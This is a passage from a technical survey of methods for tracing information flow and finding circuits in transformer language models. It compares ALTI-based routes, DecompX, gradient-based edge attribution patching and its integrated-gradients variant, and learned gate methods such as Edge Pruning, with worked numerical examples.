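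The Berlin group also compared ALTI-Logit with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which redistributes the logit backward through the layers to the input. ALTI-Logit beat LRP and its newer variant AttnLRP on both GPT-2 models tested. On Llama-3.2-1B, a 2024 Meta model, AttnLRP scored 0.81 and ALTI-Logit 0.62, perhaps partly because ALTI-Logit also gave a lot of credit to the marker that opens the text. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the order changed between model families, but the change is a reason for caution about any attribution method tested only on GPT-2.

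### Objections to multiplying shares

The main objection to rollout and its descendants is that they reduce a vector to a number too early. Suppose the vector at some position is $(2, 3)$, where token A contributed $(2, 0)$ and token B contributed $(0, 3)$. ALTI gives A a share of 0.4 and B a share of 0.6. If a head in the next layer reads only the first coordinate, everything it copies comes from A. But the matrix product still attributes 60% of it to B, because it uses the same shares for every component that reads the vector. Modarressi and colleagues consider this the most important weakness of the approach.

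The shares are also never negative, so the signs in ALTI-Logit come from whole positions. In the example with two tokens, the first token got −0.4 because it made up 40% of a vector that lowered the logit. Its own part of that vector might have raised the logit, while the second token's part lowered it by more.

The third objection is that ALTI leaves out the feed-forward blocks, and ALTI-Logit counts the logits they add at the final position without tracing them to any token. In the greater-than task, for example, the blocks would get the credit for favoring later years, and the "32" they rely on would get none. The 2023 paper itself shows why this matters, reporting single neurons in late feed-forward blocks that consistently favor singular nouns after "this" or "that". Value Zeroing covers the feed-forward block, but Mohebbi's team also used rollout to combine the layers.

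DecompX avoids all three problems by keeping the vectors. It writes the vector at each position as a sum with one part for every input token,

$$x_i = \sum_k x_{i \leftarrow k}$$

and sends each part through the next layer separately. Attention is straightforward, since with fixed weights it only multiplies and adds. Layer normalization works as in the decomposition by Kobayashi's group. In the feed-forward block, each neuron applies a nonlinear function $f$ to its total input $z$. DecompX replaces the function with a straight line through the origin that gives the same output for this input:

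$$f(z) = \theta z = \sum_k \theta z_k, \qquad \theta = \frac{f(z)}{z}$$

Here $z_k$ is the part of the neuron's input that comes from token $k$. DecompX also divides the model's constant vectors among the tokens and continues the decomposition through the classifier. Each token therefore gets a positive or negative number, and these numbers add up to the class score.

The straight line gives the exact total but can misrepresent the individual contributions. For example, if token A contributes 1 and token B contributes −2 to a neuron that outputs zero whenever its input is negative, the total input is −1. The output and the slope $\theta$ are then zero, so both tokens are assigned a contribution of zero. But the neuron would have been active without B, so B did affect the output.

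In the test with masked words, DecompX produced a drop of 0.627 on movie reviews, compared with ALTI's 0.416, and also had the largest drop on the other three datasets. Its developers removed one component at a time to find the source of this advantage. Leaving out the classifier hurt performance more than leaving out the feed-forward blocks, so much of the gain seems to come from tying the explanation to the output, which ALTI-Logit also does. Keeping the vectors helped too, since even without the feed-forward blocks and the constants, DecompX did better than GlobEnc, a 2022 method that puts vector norms into the rollout product.

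The developers tested DecompX only on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, and said they lacked the resources for larger models such as GPT-2. LRP and AttnLRP, which also go through the feed-forward blocks, work on GPT-2 and Llama. AttnLRP drops one more assumption by splitting credit equally between an attention weight and the value vector it multiplies, then following the weight's half back to the queries and keys. A word can then get credit for directing a head's attention as well as for what the head copied. The even split is a convention, though, and the experiments can't show that it is right.

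### Heads and layers

All these methods can produce a single number per input token, which doesn't show how the information traveled. ALTI-Logit can show part of the route, because $T^l_{t,j}$ is a sum over heads and each head's term has its own effect on the logit. Ferrando and colleagues applied this to an IOI sentence and found large effects in layers 10 and 11 of GPT-2 small. These effects came from heads that Wang's team had already identified by patching, some of which raise the logit of the correct name while others lower it.

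But this works only for heads that write directly to the final position. Heads that move information between earlier positions appear only inside the shares $m^{l-1}_{j,s}$, where the matrix product has added all the paths together. In the two-token example, the first token reached the end by two paths, contributing 0.30 and 0.28, but the product gives only their sum, 0.58.

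## How does the information-flow-routes method extract a graph from one forward pass?

Ferrando and Voita keep such paths separate by not multiplying the shares. They use ALTI to judge each step of a path separately and keep every step whose share exceeds a threshold. In the two-token example, any threshold below 0.30 would keep both paths in the graph. The routes show which positions, heads and feed-forward blocks the information passed through to reach a prediction, but they don't give a total for each word of the prompt.

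Ferrando and Voita released the method as a preprint, then presented it at the NLP conference EMNLP in November 2024. The formulas and the algorithm are the same in both versions. The description of the method differs mainly in that some practical details about heads and feed-forward blocks are in an appendix in the conference paper.

### States as nodes, components as edges

The nodes of the graph are successive states of the residual stream. Each position has one node for the token's starting vector and two more for every layer, one after the attention block and one after the feed-forward block. GPT-2 small therefore has 25 nodes per position, or 350 for the 14 tokens of the Mary-and-John prompt. Below, $x^{l}_i$ is the state at position $i$ after layer $l$, and $x^{lA}_i$ is the state after that layer's attention block.

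The edges are the operations that turn lower states into higher ones. The state $x^{lA}_i$ receives an attention edge from every position up to and including $i$ in the layer below, and a residual edge representing the vector that the position already had. The state $x^{l}_i$ receives only two edges, both from $x^{lA}_i$, one for the feed-forward block and one for the residual connection. For the 14-token prompt, the complete graph has 1,764 edges.

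In the routes graph, the nodes are states and the heads belong to the edges, whereas circuit researchers usually draw the components as nodes. No edge skips a state, so the output of a head in layer 2 has to travel up through the residual edges to reach a block in layer 9. The graph can show that the head contributed to the state in layer 2 and that later states built on it, but it has no edge to show that the layer 9 block used that head's output.

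### Scoring the edges

Each node above the bottom row is the sum of the vectors from its incoming edges. An edge's importance is its share of that sum, as measured by ALTI, so the importances of the edges into each node add up to one.

At an attention node, Ferrando and Voita call each head's term from one source position a sub-edge. To get the importance of the edge from position $j$ to position $i$, they add up the shares of the heads:

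$$e_{i,j} = \begin{cases} \sum_h e^h_{i,j} & \text{if } j \neq i \\ \sum_h e^h_{i,i} + e^{\text{res}}_i & \text{if } j = i \end{cases}$$

Here $e^h_{i,j}$ is the share of head $h$'s sub-edge and $e^{\text{res}}_i$ is the share of the residual vector. The second line combines everything a position passes to itself, through the heads and the residual connection, into a single edge.

In their experiments, however, Ferrando and Voita applied the threshold before this addition. They removed every sub-edge below it, along with the residual term if that was also too small, rescaled the remaining shares to add up to one, and only then summed over heads. Suppose all 12 heads read from "Mary" with a share of 0.02 each. If the shares are summed first, as in the formula, the edge from "Mary" has an importance of 0.24 and passes a threshold of 0.04. If the threshold is applied first, all 12 sub-edges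 fall below it and the edge disappears. Ferrando and Voita say they saw no significant difference between the two procedures, but give no figures. The preprint explains this step in the main text, while the conference version explains it in the appendix, so someone who codes the method from the conference paper's main text will build a slightly different program.

### The search from the top down

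With the scores defined, the algorithm is short:

1. Start with a single node, the top state at the last position.
2. Score the edges that enter each current node. Add every edge with an importance above the threshold $\tau$ to the graph, together with the node it comes from.
3. Make the newly reached nodes the current ones and go back to step 2. Stop when there are no edges left to follow.

Take a model with one layer and one attention head, which has read three tokens and is about to predict the fourth. Let $\tau$ be 0.1, and suppose for simplicity that the head takes nothing from the third token itself. The search then goes as follows:

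| Node | Incoming edge | Importance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x^{1}_3$ (top) | Residual, from $x^{1A}_3$ | 0.65 | Keep |
| $x^{1}_3$ (top) | Feed-forward block, from $x^{1A}_3$ | 0.35 | Keep |
| $x^{1A}_3$ | Residual, from token 3 | 0.55 | Keep |
| $x^{1A}_3$ | Head, from token 1 | 0.40 | Keep |
| $x^{1A}_3$ | Head, from token 2 | 0.05 | Drop |

Both edges at the top lead to $x^{1A}_3$, so the search examines only that node next. From there it reaches tokens 1 and 3. The finished graph has four nodes and four edges, and excludes token 2. Rescaling the shares after dropping the weak sub-edge raises the residual edge from 0.55 to 0.58 and the head's edge from 0.40 to 0.42.

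In a deeper model, tokens 1 and 3 would be intermediate states with their own edges, and the search would continue from both. It would continue below position 2 only if another edge led there. A route can also end before it reaches the prompt if a node draws on so many small terms that none passes the threshold.

All the scores come from one run of the unmodified model, so removing one edge doesn't change the score of another. The order of the search therefore doesn't affect the graph, unlike in ACDC, and raising the threshold can only remove edges. The same run contains the states at every earlier position, so one can explain an earlier prediction by starting the search there, without running the model again.

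Ferrando and Voita give no rule for choosing the threshold $\tau$. They used 0.04 for their example graph of the Mary-and-John sentence, 0.03 when they compared heads with published circuits, and 0.01 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a 2023 Meta model. In GPT-2 small, an attention node at the second token has 25 terms, so a sub-edge with an average share is right at the 0.04 threshold. At the fourteenth token, with 169 terms, the average share is about 0.006, far below that threshold. Attention usually concentrates on a few tokens, which reduces the effect, but the same $\tau$ will still tend to be stricter in longer texts and in models with more heads per layer.

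### What it means that every score is local

An edge's importance is relative only to the other edges that enter the same node. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1 and a path contains four attention edges, each with an importance of 0.12. The search keeps all four, even though their product is only about 0.0002. If another edge enters the last attention node directly with an importance of 0.09, the search drops it, although it scores more than 400 times as high as the entire four-step path under rollout's product.

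For this reason, the graph can't be used to rank the words in the prompt. A word at the end of a long path may have contributed almost nothing to the final state. The path shows only that each state on it was an important input to the next. This is useful for finding mechanisms that work in several stages, where an early step may contribute little to the output but still be necessary. Multiplying the edge importances along the path would make such a step hard to see.

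Leaving out the multiplication does not solve the problem that heads read selectively. If a head uses only the part of a vector that came from token A, the search still keeps the edge from token B as long as B's share of the vector passes the threshold, because the search cannot detect which part the head used.

Ferrando and Voita chose ALTI because it is simple and easy to implement, and because it had worked in applications such as detecting hallucinated translations. But that success came from multiplying the scores across all layers, a step they left out. ALTI's single-layer scores did poorly in the grammar test by Mohebbi's team. That test used a different kind of transformer and the older version of ALTI, so it doesn't settle how good the scores are in GPT-2, but it is closer than hallucination detection to how the routes use ALTI.

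### Closeness to a state is not effect on a word

The search begins at the final state and never uses the output matrix that turns this state into logits. The graph for the Mary-and-John sentence is therefore the same whether one is explaining the high score for "Mary" or the lower score for "John". With ALTI-Logit, published a year earlier, the two explanations can differ.

The search can drop an edge that matters to the prediction. Suppose the last attention node is $(10, 1)$, the sum of a residual vector $(10, 0)$ and a head's term $(0, 1)$. Suppose also that the feed-forward block adds nothing and that only the second coordinate affects the choice between "Mary" and "John". The residual vector's share is 0.91 and the head's is 0.09. With a threshold of 0.1, the search drops the head's edge, even though the preference for "Mary" comes entirely from the head.

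The threshold can also let in heads that have nothing to do with the choice of name, such as a head that adds a long vector at every position whatever the text. One can look for such heads by comparing the routes with those extracted for a contrastive prompt. To compare heads across many prompts, Ferrando and Voita count a head as active when at least one of its sub-edges is in the graph, then calculate how often each head is active.

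Because ALTI treats the attention weights as fixed, the scores also leave out a component's effect in making a later head attend to "Mary" instead of "John". ACDC can test for this kind of influence because patching a head's input changes its attention weights.

### Why feed-forward blocks score high

Ferrando and Voita note that feed-forward edges generally have higher importance than attention heads. They expected this, because the method divides an attention block into many small terms but treats a feed-forward block as one. Suppose each block accounts for 0.35 of the state it produces. The feed-forward block gets a single edge of 0.35. If the attention block's 0.35 comes equally from 12 heads, all reading from one token, each head's sub-edge gets about 0.029. A threshold of 0.04 would keep the feed-forward block and drop all 12 heads.

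They suggest that one could set separate thresholds for the two kinds of edge, but they didn't try it. Until someone does, finding a feed-forward block in the routes is weaker evidence than finding a head. Dropping a feed-forward edge has little effect on the rest of the graph, though. Both edges into the node after the block come from the same state, so the search still reaches the same positions.

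A high score isn't guaranteed, either. With only two terms in the sum, the formula for the feed-forward block's proximity reduces to

$$\max\big(0,\; \|x^{l}_i\|_1 - \|x^{lA}_i\|_1\big)$$

which is the amount by which the block lengthens the stream. A block that mainly erases something from the stream may shorten it. Its importance would then be zero and the search would drop it at any threshold, even if the erasure changed the prediction.

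### Five seconds against eight minutes

To extract the routes, the program stores the internal activations during one forward pass, then runs the scoring and the search. Ferrando and Voita report that this takes 5 seconds in total for a batch of 50 IOI prompts, while ACDC takes 8 minutes on a single GPU for a batch of the same size. They round the ratio of 96 to 100.

They took ACDC's running time from the work of Conmy's team rather than running both programs on the same machine, and they do not name the hardware behind their own figure. Still, a difference this large is plausible, given how many times ACDC has to run the model. The two programs also do different work. ACDC returns one circuit for the whole batch and checks it against the full model at every step. The routes method returns a separate graph for each prompt and skips this check, which takes up most of ACDC's running time.

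The description "one forward pass" also omits the arithmetic done afterward. For the 14-token prompt, GPT-2 small has 15,120 sub-edges across its layers, each with a vector of 768 numbers. With 1,000 tokens, the count rises to about 72 million because each position can attend to all earlier ones. A program can save work by scoring only the nodes the search reaches, but long texts will still require much more computation than a second run of the model.

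The information-flow-routes method needs no contrastive prompt, so it can be used on any sentence. This is a better reason to prefer it than its speed advantage over ACDC, which is slow compared with gradient methods. Those methods estimate the effect of patching each edge using only a handful of passes through the model in total, and they measure effects on the output, which the routes do not. Ferrando and Voita cite three gradient methods as related work but don't time them.

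### The LM Transparency Tool

Meta built the method into an interactive program, which Tufanov and colleagues presented in August 2024. The user picks a model, enters a sentence and sees the routes drawn over a grid, with a column for each token and the layers stacked from bottom to top. Circles mark the states, squares mark the feed-forward blocks, and lines mark the attention edges. The user can change the threshold and use a row of triangles at the top to switch to the prediction at another position. In an example with DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2, the routes spread over much of the grid for some predictions and were narrow for others.

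Clicking on an attention edge shows the head most responsible for it and the importance of each of the other heads. For a selected head, the tool displays the attention weights next to a map of contributions. The contributions add up to the head's importance at that position, so a head that attends strongly but adds little has a nearly empty map.

Clicking on a feed-forward block lists the neurons that contributed most to that step. This gives more detail than the routes, which treat the block as a single edge. Other tools often list the neurons with the highest activations, but a strongly activated neuron may add very little to the residual stream.

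The tool also partly makes up for the missing connection to the output by using the logit lens, which can multiply any state by the output matrix and list the tokens with the highest scores. The result is roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that state. The same calculation can be applied to the output of one block, head or neuron to list the tokens that this component promotes or suppresses.

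For example, Tufanov and colleagues gave OPT-125m, which has as many layers and heads as GPT-2 small, a sentence about a war that began in 1732. The tool showed the feed-forward block of layer 10 promoting numbers above 32. In another example, neurons in layer 5 suppressed the token the model had just read. These lists describe a component's direct effect on the logits, but not what later blocks do with its output. They also don't affect which edges enter the graph, so an edge below the threshold stays out even if its component strongly promotes the predicted word.

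Meta's developers suggest using the *LLM Transparency Tool* to find components that amplify bias, or to check whether a model takes different routes when it behaves well and when it behaves badly, but they haven't tested these uses. They have shown that the tool can handle models of up to 30 billion parameters, far larger than GPT-2 small, though models that have to be spread over several machines may not work. It supports GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 by default. Users can add any model supported by TransformerLens, a widely used Python library for reading a model's internal activations, but have to write the connecting code themselves for other models. According to the readme, the code's license forbids commercial use.

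Meta no longer seems to maintain the tool. It uploaded the first files of the online demo, *llm-transparency-tool-demo* (2024), on February 14, 2024. By about May 2025, the demo had received only six sets of changes, the most recent around October 2024. In May 2026, SourcePulse's *llm-transparency-tool*, a page on a site that tracks open-source projects, listed the main code's last change as a year old and the project's responsiveness as "Inactive". An unofficial mirror of the demo page showed a build error that same month, so the online version may no longer run. The code can still be installed locally, but it will probably need some repairs to work with a recent model.

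## How else can the connections in a model be scored?

Ferrando and Voita score an edge by its share of the state it feeds into, regardless of which word the model predicts. Other methods judge edges by their effect on the prediction. Some use gradients to estimate how much the output would change if an edge carried different information. Others train gates that shut off as much of the model as possible while leaving the output almost unchanged. Researchers in Groningen, Amsterdam and Edinburgh worked on both the gradient and gate methods.

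### Gradients that compare two words

A single backward pass, which runs from the model's output to its input, gives the gradients for every token's vector and every internal activation.

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied gradients to sentences such as "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 might complete with "barking". Ordinary gradient methods usually give the most credit to the last word, "from". That word accounts for the "-ing" form, but it doesn't explain why the model prefers "barking" to "crying". Yin and Neubig therefore took the gradient of the difference between two outputs:

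$$g^*(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}\big(q_t - q_f\big), \qquad S_i = g^*(x_i)\cdot x_i$$

$x_i$ is the vector of input token $i$, $q_t$ is the model's output for the predicted word, and $q_f$ is its output for the alternative. A positive score $S_i$ means token $i$ supports the predicted word over the alternative. In the example, "dog" supports "barking" over "crying", and "stop" supports "barking" over "walking".

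They tested this on 12 sets of BLiMP sentences with a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model and the slightly larger GPT-Neo. Overall, the contrastive scores identified the grammatically decisive word better than ordinary scores, which did not always do better than random numbers. For most methods, the improvement was larger when the decisive word was further from the prediction.

Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) built such comparisons into *Inseq*, a Python library developed mainly in Groningen for explaining models that generate text. The user can choose the quantity to explain, such as the difference in probability between two words, and can stop the backward pass at an internal layer. This makes it possible to score the model's internal activations in the same way as its input tokens:

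$$S^l_i = a^l_i \cdot \nabla_{a^l_i}\big(p_{\text{Paris}} - p_{\text{Rome}}\big)$$

where $a^l_i$ is the activation of layer $l$ at position $i$ when the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". Sarti and his co-authors call this Contrastive Attribution Tracing.

Sarti and colleagues used their scores to check a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues of which layers in GPT-2 XL matter for recalling facts. Meng's team corrupted the vectors of the subject ("Eiffel Tower"), then restored the original activations at selected positions and layers to see how far the probability of the right answer recovered. The last token of the subject was important in intermediate layers, as was the final token of the prompt in the last layers. Sarti and colleagues averaged their scores over 1,000 statements from Meng's dataset and found a similar pattern. Because the comparison uses two averaged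 plots, it supports the general location more than any individual score.

Contrastive Attribution Tracing needs one forward and one backward pass per statement, whereas Meng's method needs a new run for every site it restores. Inseq's developers acknowledge that the scores from Contrastive Attribution Tracing lack the causal guarantees of patching. Each score also covers a layer's whole activation at one position, so it doesn't show which head supplied the information or which later component used it.

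### Edge attribution patching

Multiplying an activation by its gradient roughly estimates the effect of setting the activation to zero. The gradient can also estimate the effect of replacing the activation with its value from a contrastive prompt. Neel Nanda described this idea in a 2023 blog post. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) turned it into a procedure for finding circuits, which they named edge attribution patching (EAP).

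Take an edge from a component $u$ to a later component $v$. The output of $u$ is $z_u$ on the original prompt $s$ and $z'_u$ on the contrastive prompt, so patching the edge changes the input of $v$ by $z'_u - z_u$. If $M$ is the task measure, such as the logit difference, EAP estimates the resulting change as

$$\Delta M \approx (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v M(s)$$

where $\nabla_v M(s)$ is the gradient of $M$ with respect to the input of $v$ on the original prompt. For example, suppose $z_u = (1, 0)$, $z'_u = (0, 2)$ and the gradient is $(3, -0.5)$. The input changes by $(-1, 2)$, and the estimate is $-1 \times 3 + 2 \times (-0.5) = -4$. Patching this edge should thus lower the logit difference by about 4.

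One forward pass on each prompt gives every $z_u$ and $z'_u$, and one backward pass on the original prompt gives every gradient. Scoring each of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small then takes only a multiplication.

All but 1,171 of these edges lead into the query, key or value of an attention head. The gradient also passes through the softmax that produces the attention weights, so EAP, unlike ALTI, can credit a component for making a later head attend to "Mary". To build a circuit, Syed and his co-authors rank the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keep the top $k$, so the circuit can include edges that work against the right answer.

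Attribution patching scores the edges in a model using two forward passes and one backward pass. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes these passes as finding a circuit, but the researcher still has to decide how many edges to keep and then run the model again to test the result.

Syed and colleagues found that EAP recovered published circuits better than ACDC on most of their tests, but that its estimates were poor. They compared these estimates with the results of real patching in a small model completing the documentation of Python functions. The two sets of scores were only weakly related ($R^2 = 0.27$), and EAP seemed to overestimate effects by a factor of about two. They suggested using EAP to discard most of the edges, then running ACDC on the rest.

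### When the gradient is flat

The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but a patch can change an activation a lot. Suppose the logit difference rises one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 2.5, then stays level. If the activation is 5 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrastive one, patching lowers the logit difference by 2.5. But the curve is flat at 5, so the gradient is zero and EAP predicts no effect. Something similar can happen in an attention head that already gives almost all its weight to one token, because a small change in the inputs barely affects the weights.

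The problem is unavoidable with KL divergence, which Conmy's team recommended for ACDC. On the original prompt, the divergence between the unpatched model's output and itself is zero. This is the lowest possible value, so the gradient is zero for every edge.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, found a remedy in the attribution literature. They noticed that EAP's formula was almost the same as an older one for scoring input tokens, and that integrated gradients had been invented in 2017 partly to deal with flat gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over $m$ blends of the two prompts:

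$$\Delta M \approx (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\Big(s' + \frac{k}{m}(s - s')\Big)$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the two prompts as sequences of token vectors. If the second "John" in the original becomes "Sally" in the contrastive prompt, the model processes vectors at several points between those of the two names. The researchers used $m = 5$ steps, which makes EAP-IG about five times slower than EAP, though three steps worked about as well. The number of passes still doesn't depend on the number of edges.

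In the example above, if the activation moves evenly from 0 to 5, its values in the five blends are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The table compares the resulting estimates with the effect of a real patch. It also includes a simple alternative that averages only the gradients on the two unblended prompts.

| Method | Gradients | Average | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EAP-IG, five steps | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 | −2 |
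| Average over both prompts | 1, 0 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Real patch | | | −2.5 |

The simple average is exact here only because the curve bends at the midpoint. It would fail just as EAP does on a curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. In practice, though, EAP-IG did better than the simple average on only one of six tasks.

### Testing EAP-IG on six tasks

Hanna and his co-authors judged a circuit by its faithfulness. They let the original activations pass along the circuit's edges, sent the contrastive activations along all the others, and measured how much of the model's behavior remained. If $b$ is the full model's score on the original prompts, $b'$ its score on the contrastive prompts and $m_c$ the circuit's score, then

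$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_c - b'}{b - b'}$$

On the greater-than task, $b$ was 0.81 and $b'$ was −0.46, so a circuit that scores 0.62 has a faithfulness of about 0.85. The researchers aimed for at least this faithfulness with only 1% to 2% of the edges in GPT-2 small.

They started at the logits and repeatedly added the highest-scoring edge that led into the graph so far, because simply keeping the highest-scoring edges can select heads that receive no input from the rest of the circuit. Their procedure resembles the search for information flow routes, but it compares candidate edges across the whole graph.

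| Task | Example | Contrastive change | EAP-IG compared with EAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Mary and John at the store | Second "John" becomes a third name | No clear gain; both level off near 0.6 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" (she) | "nurse" becomes "man" | No clear gain; both exceed 0.8 |
| Greater-than | "from the year 1741 to the year 17" | 1741 becomes 1701 | About 0.1 higher for small circuits |
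| Capital and country | "Tirana, the capital of" (Albania) | "Tirana" becomes another capital | At least 0.2 higher |
| Verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" (are) | "keys" becomes "key" | Much higher; EAP fails below 1,000 edges |
| Categories | "diamonds, and other" (gems) | "diamonds" becomes a member of another category | Much higher, with a gap that grows with circuit size |

On verb agreement, EAP missed the essential edge from the token vectors to the first feed-forward block. Many of the heads it selected also had no incoming edges. After the researchers removed such dead ends, nothing remained of its circuits with 100 or 200 edges.

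EAP-IG was at least as faithful as EAP on all six tasks, and it did better in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B wherever the two methods differed. It did not always match real patching. On IOI, circuits based on patching scores quickly passed 0.8 faithfulness, but EAP-IG had trouble reaching that level when it used the logit difference, though not when it used KL divergence.

On the category task, by contrast, EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, while real patching scores did not. Hanna's team warns that the circuit could have reached its high score by leaving out heads that normally hurt the model's performance.

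It is also not entirely clear why EAP-IG works. Its average error in estimating patching effects was hardly smaller than EAP's, and its ranking of all the edges was further from the true one. But it was better at identifying the 50 or so most important edges, which matter most for a small circuit. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to EAP that accounts for how the gradient changes.

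### The right heads in the wrong circuit

Hanna and colleagues showed that it can be badly misleading to judge an automatic method by how many components of a published circuit it recovers, as earlier studies often did. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-made IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. The corresponding circuit for the greater-than task reached 51%.

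A list of components leaves out the connections between them, and one missing connection can disrupt a whole chain of components. For instance, if the first feed-forward block receives only contrastive input, every later component that depends on it will also receive corrupted information, even if the circuit includes all the right heads.

The researchers also ran the circuit for each task on the other tasks. Overlap in components correlated strongly with faithfulness (0.86), mainly because circuits with almost nothing in common fail on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones succeed. Intermediate levels of overlap predicted faithfulness poorly. The circuits for categories and capitals had an overlap of 0.58 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit). The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on categories.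 The circuits for two variants of the greater-than task had a similar overlap, 0.64, and each worked well on the other's task.

This finding also applies to information flow routes, since a graph can agree with the heads in a published circuit and still lack something the model needs for the task. Hanna's team wrote that comparing Ferrando and Voita's method with EAP-IG would be valuable, but the method had no public code at the time.

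### Gates that prune attention heads

EAP scores each edge as if all the others stayed intact. Suppose two heads copy "Mary" to the final position, and either one is enough for the correct prediction. Removing one has little effect, so both may get low scores, even though removing both would ruin the prediction. Learned masks avoid this by searching for a set of parts that can be removed together.

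Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) used such gates in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, a study of translation models by researchers at Yandex, Amsterdam and Edinburgh. They multiplied the output of each head $i$ by a gate $g_i$, so that a gate of 1 leaves the head as it is and a gate of 0 switches it off. They then had to balance translation quality against the number of open gates during training. This was difficult because training relies on gradients, while the number of open gates changes only in jumps.

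They solved this with a technique that Christos Louizos, Max Welling and Diederik Kingma had published in 2018. During training, each gate is random, and the model learns how likely it is to be open. The program draws a number between 0 and 1, stretches the range slightly beyond both ends, and cuts off whatever falls outside. With a stretched range of −0.1 to 1.1, a draw of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and then exactly 0, while a draw of 0.95 becomes 1.04 and then exactly 1. The probability that a gate is open changes smoothly, so it can replace the count in the training objective:

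$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_i P(g_i \neq 0)$$

A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. By the end of training, almost every gate was either nearly always open or nearly always closed.

The encoder of the English-to-Russian model had 48 heads. Removing 38 of them lowered the model's BLEU score, which measures agreement with reference translations, by only 0.15 from about 30. On film subtitles, removing 44 heads lowered the score by 0.25. The last heads removed mostly had a recognizable function, such as attending to the neighboring word or linking a verb to its subject or object.

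However, Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder while closing the gates, so some functions moved to other heads. For example, heads that had attended to neighboring words also began to track grammatical relations. The experiment shows how few heads a translation model needs, but the surviving heads don't necessarily do what they did in the original model.

### From pruning to explanation

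Explaining an existing model requires keeping its weights fixed and training only the gates. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) did this for BERT's input tokens and internal states. Its method, DiffMask, removes as many tokens as it can while keeping the new output within a fixed distance of the original. It replaces each removed token with a learned vector, so it needs no contrastive prompt.

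They also warned that any search for the smallest sufficient input risks what they called hindsight bias. Suppose a model has to decide whether a list contains more 8s than 1s. If the answer is yes, deleting everything except a single 8 leaves the answer unchanged. But to solve the task reliably, the model must have counted all the 8s and 1s.

DiffMask counters this by training a small network on many examples instead of choosing the gates separately for each one. The network predicts which tokens can be removed from the model's internal states up to a given layer, and is never given the final answer. In the counting task, it keeps every 8 and every 1 once it has access to the hidden layer. With a 24-layer BERT model that answers questions about a passage, the network needed the states of 13 to 16 layers before it could discard the name of an irrelevant hotel.

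Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, moved the gates to the edges. They studied graph neural networks, in which nodes exchange messages along the links of a given graph, such as the grammatical structure of a sentence. Their method, GraphMask, replaces the message $m_{u,v}$ from node $u$ to node $v$ with

$$\tilde{m}_{u,v} = z_{u,v}\, m_{u,v} + (1 - z_{u,v})\, b$$

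where $z_{u,v}$ is the gate and $b$ a learned vector for that layer. In a test where the model had to compare the numbers of edges of two colors, the right answer was to keep all edges of those colors and no others. GraphMask reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 99.4 out of 100. When the researchers fitted the gates to each example separately, the score fell to 41.2, because the method dropped most of the edges that the model had counted.

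Gates of this kind have since been applied to neurons and attention heads. *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021) uses them to find the smallest set of neurons that must be changed to make a model favor a different verb form. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) mentions recent work by Nam and colleagues, who train gates to distinguish heads that help with a task from heads that interfere with it.

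### Edge Pruning

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, applied gates to the edges of a transformer. They worked at Princeton and based their method on one for shrinking models, but it uses the same random gates and a formula much like GraphMask's. The input to component $i$ becomes

$$\sum_{j<i} \big(z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j\big)$$

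where $y_j$ is the output of an earlier component $j$ and $\tilde{y}_j$ its output on the contrastive prompt. Closing a gate thus has the same effect as patching that edge. Each component now receives its own mixture of earlier outputs, so the program can't add them all to one shared residual stream. It has to keep a list of the separate outputs, which takes more memory.

Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts only the gates, to match the full model's output while closing a chosen proportion of the edges. The program then rounds each gate to 0 or 1, and the open edges form the circuit.

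On a version of IOI with 30 templates, Bhaskar and his co-authors compared three methods using circuits that each kept about 3.4% of the edges. They measured the KL divergence between each circuit and the full model on new prompts, where lower is better. A random choice between the two names would give 0.69.

| Method | KL, 200 prompts | Time | KL, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Not run | |
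| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Edge Pruning found by far the most faithful circuits, and its running time barely increased with the number of prompts because the researchers fixed the number of training steps. But it had an advantage, because it trained directly on the quantity being compared. The main experiments also leave out EAP-IG, so they don't show how large its lead would be over a better gradient method.

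The researchers then applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a model over 100 times the size of GPT-2 small, on the task of judging whether a logical expression is true. A circuit with 1,041 of the model's 3.9 million edges answered 79.25% of the questions correctly, compared with 82% for the full model. A thousand edges are still too many to interpret easily, and training the gates required 32 H100 GPUs.

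Edge Pruning uses one set of gates for all the prompts in a task, which makes it harder for the method to fit the quirks of a single sentence. Hindsight bias is still possible. If two heads copy "Mary" and one is enough, training will tend to close the other's gates, although the full model uses both. Bhaskar and colleagues caution that a circuit can reproduce the output perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes it.

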